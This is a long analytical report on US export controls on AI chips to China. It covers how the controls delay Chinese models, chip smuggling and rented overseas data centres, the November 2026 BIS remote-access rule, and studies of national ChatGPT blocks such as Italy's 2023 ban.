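| 15-fold | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 60-fold | less than 1 | 3 | 7 |

The same barrier causes a shorter delay when costs fall faster. A barrier that triples a laboratory's costs delays it by a year if costs fall threefold a year, but by only about three months if they fall sixtyfold a year.

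A constant *k* produces a constant delay. If *k* and *g* both stay at 3, Chinese laboratories get every new capability a year later than they otherwise would, now and a decade from now. Lengthening the delay to two years requires *k* to rise to 9, and three years requires 27.

If Washington keeps the same limit on the chips China can buy while American laboratories get better ones, *k* rises, but if it raises the limit as the technology improves, *k* stays roughly steady. Trump appears to favour a rising limit. He allowed sales of the H200 when Nvidia was already selling the more advanced Blackwell chips, and in November 2026 he suggested that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such a policy could keep Chinese laboratories behind, but it wouldn't make them fall further behind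 each year.

Rising budgets shorten the delay. If a Chinese laboratory's budget grows *b*-fold a year, the delay becomes ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *b*). With *k* and *g* at 3, a budget that doubles every year cuts the delay from 12 months to about 7, and one that triples cuts it to 6. American budgets are also growing. If they grow faster than Chinese ones, each new capability initially costs more relative to Chinese budgets than the last, and the lag increases even if the barrier adds no more delay than before.

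Money helps less when the barrier limits the number of chips a laboratory can get. A laboratory that needs 30,000 chips but can get only 10,000 has a third of the compute it wants, whatever its budget. This is roughly equivalent to a *k* of 3, but only more chips or better methods can reduce the delay.

The true value of *k* is unknown. By the end of October 2026, according to one person quoted by CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier. This doesn't establish that *k* was 3, because the earlier price may already have included a premium and prices may have risen elsewhere too. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

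### How fast costs fall

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a nine-month halving time for the compute needed for image recognition, which implies a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. Their image-classifier example implies a faster fall, about 3.8-fold a year, because it includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods. Both estimates concern image recognition and may not apply to today's language models.

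Epoch AI's published figures allow a rough check. Its capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score, and Epoch also estimates how many computing operations were used to train some models. The table lists several of these models, and an asterisk marks the more speculative compute estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release of the tested version | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score |
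|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 27* | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500* | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66* | 150.0 |
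| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15* | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 got a higher score with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies that compute requirements fell at least 2.5-fold a year. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gives an eightfold fall in nine months, or about 15-fold a year. If the controls triple the cost of access (*k* = 3), the delay is 14 months at the slower rate and five months at the faster one.

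Comparisons over shorter periods can give absurd results. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute, which would mean that the compute needed falls several thousandfold a year. Differences between the two companies, or errors in the estimates, must explain most of that saving. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models. The figures leave out compute spent on experiments, which can be very large. The sixtyfold rate in the earlier table is best treated as an extreme case.

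More efficient training also benefits the leading developers, as Pilz and colleagues point out. If DeepSeek halves the compute a task needs, an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can adopt the same method and keep its tenfold lead in effective compute.

### Chinese compute and Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have trained their models with much less compute than the largest American training runs used. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Three of the four compute estimates are speculative, but the differences are large enough that moderate errors would not remove them. The differences may partly reflect how much each company chose to spend on training.

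The estimates are for individual models, not each country's total stock of chips. American companies also had far more money to spend. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, and that American organisations produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Some of the difference in compute would probably exist even if China could buy any chip it wanted.

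Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler was defending the controls, and production may have grown considerably since then.

Chinese chips are also limited in quality. In November 2026 CNA still described the H200 as more capable than any Chinese alternative, and especially useful for training because of Nvidia's software. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025. Beijing's reported plan to reserve H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference suggests that its officials also considered Chinese chips weaker for training. Inference is easier to divide among slower chips because each user's request can run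 separately.

The controls on memory and equipment make these problems harder to solve. Chinese chip designers can't freely use leading foreign factories, and Chinese factories can't freely buy the best machines. These controls may take longer to affect AI than a ban on finished chips, because factories can keep using the equipment and memory they already have. Their effects may also last longer, because building a replacement for a chipmaking machine is harder than smuggling chips.

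### The lag of Chinese models

Epoch AI's seven-month lag is an average, and the lag has changed over time. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, about three points below OpenAI's o1, released the month before. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0 and Qwen3-Max 145.3. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap of nearly nine points equals seven to eight months of progress. The scores are uncertain, however, and Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is about 140 to 153.

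Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of eight points, or four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag may have been shorter than in earlier years, although comparing open with closed models is not the same as comparing Chinese with US models. At the average pace of progress, eight points would represent about seven months. The two measures can disagree just after the frontier jumps, because a follower may then be far below the newest model but not far behind the previous one.

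The American evaluators at CAISI found more persistent weaknesses. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models. In April 2026, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a general score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

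How far V4 trailed depended heavily on the test. It solved 96 per cent of the problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, while GPT-5.5 solved 99 per cent. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. Tests on which every good model gets nearly full marks make the two countries look closer than they are. This may partly explain why Stanford's AI Index said the performance gap had largely closed.

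DeepSeek said in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council thought the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. DeepSeek had an incentive to present its model favourably, so its statement is strong evidence that V4 was at least a few months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. An independent index ranked K3 third in the world. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

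Chinese laboratories have stayed within about a year of the frontier for most of the time since 2023, and often within a few months. The controls have therefore not fulfilled the strongest hope for them, which was to keep Chinese companies from building highly capable models at all. It is harder to determine how much more advanced those companies' models would be without the controls.

### How much AI China can run

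Training one model takes only a certain number of chips, so a shortage may have a larger effect on a laboratory's other work. If an American company has a million chips and a Chinese company has 100,000, and each uses 30,000 to train a model of similar quality, the American company has 970,000 left for experiments and customers and the Chinese company has 70,000. The American company has 10 times as many chips in total, but nearly 14 times as many for other uses.

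Chinese companies have tried to buy large quantities of weaker hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the American rules, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The order's list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. Its size suggests that the companies expected heavy demand for inference and could not meet it with Chinese chips alone.

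Efficient models partly make up for scarce chips, because a laboratory that halves the compute each answer needs can serve twice as many users with the same chips. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

Prices are only indirect evidence of the shortage, since a company can charge little for a model while limiting how many people use it. CAISI also ran V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, so its test doesn't show how well the model runs on Chinese chips. The best evidence would be how many requests each country's laboratories answer and how many they have to turn away, but companies seldom publish those figures.

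### Have the controls held China back?

Chinese companies behave as if a lack of chips limits them. They have paid high prices on the unofficial market and ordered millions of weaker cards. Moonshot also expected that losing its overseas compute would slow its releases. The purchases are stronger evidence than company statements, because a laboratory that trails its rivals has an incentive to blame the chip controls.

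Even so, the delay was probably shorter than a simple calculation suggests. If the controls tripled the cost of compute (*k* = 3) and costs fell threefold a year, the formula gives a delay of 12 months, but Chinese models lagged American ones by only seven months on average. If the controls had caused the full 12-month delay, Chinese models would have led by five months without them, which is unlikely given how much more American companies were spending. Either *k* was below 3, costs fell faster, budgets grew quickly, or Chinese laboratories found ways around part of the barrier. If costs fell 15-fold a year, the same barrier would account for five of the seven months, leaving two for other causes.

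The January 2026 relaxation might have been a better test. If Chinese laboratories had received several hundred thousand H200s that spring, researchers could have measured whether the lag shrank over the following year. But Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia later ended its shipments. Any improvement in Chinese models during the first half of 2026 can't have come from the licensed H200s, because almost none had arrived.

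The evidence is therefore consistent with the controls delaying the best Chinese models by a few months, and probably doing more to limit how much AI China could run. It does not rule out a delay close to zero for a well-funded laboratory that could get most of the chips it needed abroad.

### Have they helped China instead?

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and that Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If they are right, the controls may have shortened the lag or may eventually do so.

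DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of efficiency. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slower links. OpenAI achieved something similar with plenty of chips. Its gpt-oss-120b used slightly more training compute than the first version of DeepSeek-R1 and got almost the same score seven months later. The comparison isn't decisive, because OpenAI may have learned from DeepSeek's published methods, but it does show that scarcity isn't necessary for efficiency, since any lab can use the compute it saves to train a better model.

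Scarcity can also slow the search for better methods, because researchers usually discover them through experiments that require chips. An engineer with few chips has a stronger reason to look for savings but fewer chances to test ideas. The controls sped up this search overall only if the extra motivation outweighed the lost experiments, and no available data separate the two effects.

The case is stronger for Chinese chips. According to James's August 2026 headline, homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market. Nvidia said that month that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Customers who can't buy Nvidia's products give Chinese designers money, orders and practical experience. They also write software for Chinese chips, which makes it easier to keep using those chips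 if Nvidia returns.

However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had pursued one for decades. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei without the controls, though perhaps with less money and less cooperation from Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia. Even when Washington relaxed its rules, Beijing protected domestic chipmakers by refusing to admit most of the H200s. The controls may have made officials more cautious, since losing its chip supply once gave China good reason to expect to lose it again.

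Chip controls and equipment controls also have opposite effects on a company such as Huawei. The ban on foreign chips gives it customers, while the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. Chinese chipmakers would benefit most from a policy that kept out American chips but allowed free trade in equipment. Selling American chips while restricting equipment would help them least, but it would give Chinese laboratories more compute immediately.

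Domestic substitution could therefore weaken the controls over time, though it has not done so yet. If Chinese chips become as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, *k* falls towards 1 and the delay disappears, regardless of which chip exports the US allows. While Chinese factories remain short of equipment and memory, a protected market can help them improve without giving Chinese laboratories all the compute they want.

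## Smuggled chips and rented overseas data centres

Chinese laboratories that can't buy enough American chips at home can pay smugglers to bring them in, or rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. Migration researchers would call both substitutions of place. Renting is probably the larger route. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. These forecasts come from one organisation and appear to predate the American rule of November 2026 meant to stop such renting.

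### What smuggling costs

A smuggler typically arranges for a company in a third country to buy the chips, then ships them on to China. The buyer in China pays for the chips and the middlemen, plus a premium for the risk that customs officers seize the shipment. The buyer may also have to do without the manufacturer's repairs and technical support.

The clearest measure of this extra cost is the street price of a server in China divided by its price where anyone may buy it. If a server costs $400,000 in Singapore and $900,000 in Shenzhen, the barrier multiplies the hardware price by 2.25. A laboratory's total costs rise by less, because it pays the same as before for staff, electricity and buildings. If servers would have made up half its budget at the Singapore price, its total costs rise by a factor of about 1.6. H200 server prices in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026,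 which suggests that smugglers were not bringing in enough chips to meet demand, but that figure does not compare Chinese prices with prices elsewhere.

Researchers have to estimate the volume of smuggled chips indirectly. One method is to compare the chips a country imports with the chips its data centres appear to be running. Suppose a data centre imports 10,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. At full load, it should draw 15 megawatts. If it draws only 5, most of the chips are idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. Such checks may soon become easier in Malaysia. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

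The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, says the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies they suspected of diverting chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The reports don't establish how many chips went there, if any did.

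Still, the deals are large enough that one dishonest buyer could matter. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. A buyer that diverted a tenth of them would send 30,000 to China.

### Why renting was not an export

When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, it sends data and instructions to the chip and receives the results, while the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider does not ship any "commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

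BIS had closed a related gap in October 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. A Chinese company therefore could not buy chips and install them in its own building in Malaysia. But the rule did not specify whether a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent chips this way, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

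In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He also said ByteDance was one of the largest customers of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google.

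Renting has drawbacks for a Chinese laboratory, which must send its data abroad, trust the operator with its models, and accept that a change in American policy could end the contract. A smuggled chip is harder to take back. But a renter pays no smuggler and can get chips in large, well-connected groups, which suits training. Before November 2026, renting also carried little legal risk, so many companies had no reason to smuggle.

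### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to limit overseas data centres. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, that could import chips without a licence. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the system as global rationing, with national caps on computing power for dozens of other countries, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

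Small orders did not count against the caps. Each customer could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. Companies could also apply for approval to build large data centres abroad. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least three-quarters of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

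The rule also covered the most powerful closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and that officials would refuse it by default except for the 18 allies. Few models were that large, and of the ten whose training compute the previous section listed, only Grok 4 exceeds the threshold on Epoch AI's estimates.

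Officials can enforce national caps mainly by counting chips, but the caps apply regardless of who uses the chips. A Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to a German carmaker would have used up the same quota as one that rented them to ByteDance.

Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. Companies did not have to meet most of its requirements until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them. Chinese companies could keep renting overseas data centres for the next eighteen months. When BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, it also removed the control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

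### The rule of November 2026

The Trump administration's replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits the computing power that foreign data centres can provide to Chinese customers. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case. It released the text on 16 November 2026, and the requirement took effect three days later.

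Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, and the threshold of 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without needing a licence under this part of the rule. According to National Law Review, 334 of the newer B200s cross the threshold.

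A laboratory with 757 H100s could complete a final training run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about seven years. Both figures assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, a plausible rate, for a combined total of about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. The threshold therefore makes the largest training runs impractical but leaves enough compute to train a strong model, though not to run the experiments that usually come first.

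A laboratory can't escape the threshold by spreading a training run over several sites, because data centres that share work as a single system have their chips counted together, even if their only link is digital. Unconnected data centres are counted separately, so ten sites with 750 H100s each could serve as many chatbot users as 7,500 H100s at one site. The rule therefore probably restricts training more tightly than inference.

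Suppliers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own clients, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those clients. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use.

A data centre also needs a licence if it begins renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the sale, even if it bought its chips from someone else. Centres that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a centre that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

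To curb smuggling, the rule separately requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips through to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, but the limit on renting still applies to them. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but it needs one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese laboratory.

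### What the rule leaves open

Data centres may rent any number of chips to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could help social media companies such as ByteDance. Chips used for recommender systems can usually train language models too, so the data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

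The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review notes that chips installed there have never been exported, so renting them out does not trigger the new requirement. A Chinese laboratory might in theory switch from renting a data centre in Johor to renting one in Texas, where American officials could watch it more closely or cut it off.

The law firm WilmerHale also considers it unclear whether existing law lets BIS enforce every part of the rule. Its reason is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new authority to regulate renting, and Congress has not passed the bill.

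BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. It says the 2023 rule covered chips bought for a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the centre's compute. A centre that has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company is over that threshold but under the new one, while a centre that has 10,000 and rents 900 to a Chinese company is over the new threshold but under the old one. BIS has urged companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable, but they may still frighten some operators into dropping Chinese customers before any court considers the question.

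### First reactions

Shares in companies that depend on the data centre boom fell the next day. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, both Malaysian, each lost nearly 20 per cent, and that YTL Power, which builds AI data centres with Nvidia, lost almost 10 per cent. Investors evidently expected these companies to lose business under the rule, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese laboratories will lose. Singapore's government began talks with American officials about how they would apply the rule.

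China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing did not retaliate at once. Eight days after the announcement, it extended until 27 January 2027 a pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). China's official account of that month's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping also did not mention chips.

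In Washington, the chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule, but the administration was divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual for a rule that the Commerce Department must enforce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the announcement and returned on 23 November with Trump's help. Huang opposes strict chip controls, so his return may make generous licensing more likely. The rule gives officials wide discretion, and they could weaken it considerably without amending it.

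### How far closing the route could raise costs

If the Institute for Progress is right about renting, and the rule stopped all of it without China replacing the lost compute, China would have about two-thirds of the advanced compute it would otherwise have had at the end of 2027. That is roughly equivalent to multiplying costs by 1.5. The formula in the previous section then gives a delay of about four months if the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, and less than two months if it falls 15-fold.

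Smuggling alone could hardly fill the gap, because it would have to grow to between five and six times its forecast level. Chinese chips and legal imports, which presumably make up the remaining 60 per cent or so, would have to grow by a little over half. Chinese factories may be unable to raise output that much by 2027, but Beijing could release some of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

A national average understates the effect on a laboratory that rents most of its chips. A hypothetical laboratory has a budget of 12,500 units, where one unit rents one chip for a year in a large foreign data centre. When the rule closes that route, the laboratory turns to small data centres, which charge a little more, and to Chinese and smuggled chips, whose prices rise because other laboratories want them too. The table counts chips of equal performance.

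| Route | Chips before | Cost per chip before | Chips after | Cost per chip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large foreign data centres | 6,000 | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Small foreign data centres | 0 | – | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Chinese chips | 3,000 | 1.5 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 1,000 | 2.0 | 700 | 3.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,700 | |

With the same budget, the laboratory ends up with a third fewer chips, which delays it by about four months if costs fall threefold a year. If it had found no replacement for the 6,000 rented chips, it would have had only 4,000 and been delayed by ten months. Substitutes remove more than half of the delay in this example, even though each costs more than the route that closed. A richer laboratory could outbid the others for smuggled and Chinese chips, so the rule may hurt smaller companies more than ByteDance or Alibaba.

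One argument for leaving the renting route partly open is that a foreign operator can monitor how its customers use rented chips and switch them off in a crisis. If Chinese laboratories replace those chips with smuggled ones, the United States loses both advantages, and if they replace them with Huawei's, it also helps a competitor grow. Supporters of the rule can reply that the ability to cut off access matters little if no government ever uses it, and that laboratories keep the models they trained on rented chips after the contract ends. This reply is stronger for training than for inference, because a company that loses the chips serving its users has to find others immediately.

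### Figures that would show an effect in 2027

The earliest evidence will probably be the number of licences BIS grants to existing data centres around the February deadline. If BIS approves nearly all applications, Chinese companies will keep most of the computing capacity they rent, and the rule will mainly add paperwork. If it refuses many, the effect will depend on whether the centres disconnect their Chinese customers.

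Comparing prices with those from just before 19 November 2026 would show whether those customers found alternatives. If the rule works, rents in Malaysian data centres should fall as Chinese customers leave, and smuggled servers in mainland China should become more expensive relative to the same servers abroad. A fall in rents without a rise in the price of smuggled servers would suggest that Chinese companies had found other chips or needed fewer than expected.

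Import figures for the five countries will be harder to interpret. A fall in Malaysian chip imports could mean less renting, less smuggling or a delay while importers wait for licences. Imports by American companies, which don't need a licence for those countries, might rise at the same time. An unusually large number of data centres renting just under 12 million TPP to Chinese customers would be clearer evidence, because it would show that operators were adjusting their business to the rule. It would also show how much renting continued under the rule.

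The effect on models will take longer to appear. Longer gaps between Moonshot's major releases in 2027 would fit its own forecast of the effect of losing overseas compute, but a block on distillation or a failed training run could also cause a delay. Estimates of the compute used to train new Chinese models would help separate these causes. If laboratories that used to rent compute abroad start training smaller models while those with their own chips do not, the rule is the most likely reason.

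## Blocking chatbots by country

Chip controls make it harder to train and run AI models, while country blocks only make it harder to use a model that somebody else runs. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, and by 2024 Google excluded the same three from its Gemini app, as Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) note in *Where there's a will there's a way*. Providers check where a connection comes from, and may ask for a phone number or payment card from a country they serve. Governments sometimes add their own blocks. Chinese officials, for example, told the country's big technology companies not to offer ChatGPT.

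Programmers and scientists publish much of their work, which has allowed researchers to look for signs of what these blocks did.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. The authority lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans.

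The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

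effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

This removes permanent differences between the countries, as well as anything that changed in all of them at once.

Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release (a version of a program that others can install) fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, about half the average of 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days there was no significant effect. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* reported the conclusion that productivity in the industry had come to depend on ChatGPT.

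The result was weaker than it looked. The economists tested four measures of activity on two groups of users, and only one of the eight estimates was significant. If the tests were independent and the block had no effect, the chance of at least one significant estimate would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. A fall of half is also hard to believe. Even if everyone who relied on ChatGPT had stopped publishing, releases would have halved only if those people had produced half of them, four months after ChatGPT came out.

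Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper in June 2024 with a new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before and four after the block. They also used broader measures of output instead of releases, and no longer found an overall fall. On an average day, 23.1 per cent of users did some productive work. The block changed this share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

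The new version did find differences between less and more experienced users. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 8 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Only the rise in accepted changes was still clearly significant after a correction for the number of tests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

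Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that four days is too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. In their data, novices lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

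The 6.4 per cent is an average that includes programmers who never used ChatGPT and those who got around the block. If half of the programmers used it and half of those users kept their access, only a quarter lost access, and their output would have had to fall by about 26 per cent. That is conceivable, since a field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite found that programmers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. But if most users got around the block, the output of the rest would have had to fall by an implausibly large amount. Either the block kept many programmers from ChatGPT for weeks, or the estimate is too high, perhaps because something else changed in Italy during those months.

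Many Italians looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 0-to-100 index of search interest. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

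These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT. Searches could have fallen because people had found a VPN or because they had lost interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their computers, so some programmers may have had ChatGPT at home but not at work. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available, so programmers who obeyed the block had a partial substitute.

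### Why Chinese scientists appeared to use ChatGPT more

The Italian block ended too soon to show the effects of a block that lasts for years. Bao and colleagues studied lasting blocks by looking for ChatGPT's style in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The team had ChatGPT polish copies of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies from the originals. The originals were 5,000 abstracts in biology and medicine and 20,000 from arXiv, which covers fields such as computing, mathematics and physics.

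They then applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints posted between 2019 and March 2024. By August 2023 it flagged 22.3 per cent of preprints from China, compared with 11.1 per cent of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. Chinese chatbots probably don't explain the gap, because Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major one, didn't open to the public until the end of that month.

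The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the classifier flagged preprints whose authors all lacked legal access. The first period ends when Google announced its own chatbot, so ChatGPT was the only major one available during that period.

| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 | +2.2 |
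| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 | +2.2 |

None of the differences in the first ten weeks is statistically significant, while all three for the whole period are.

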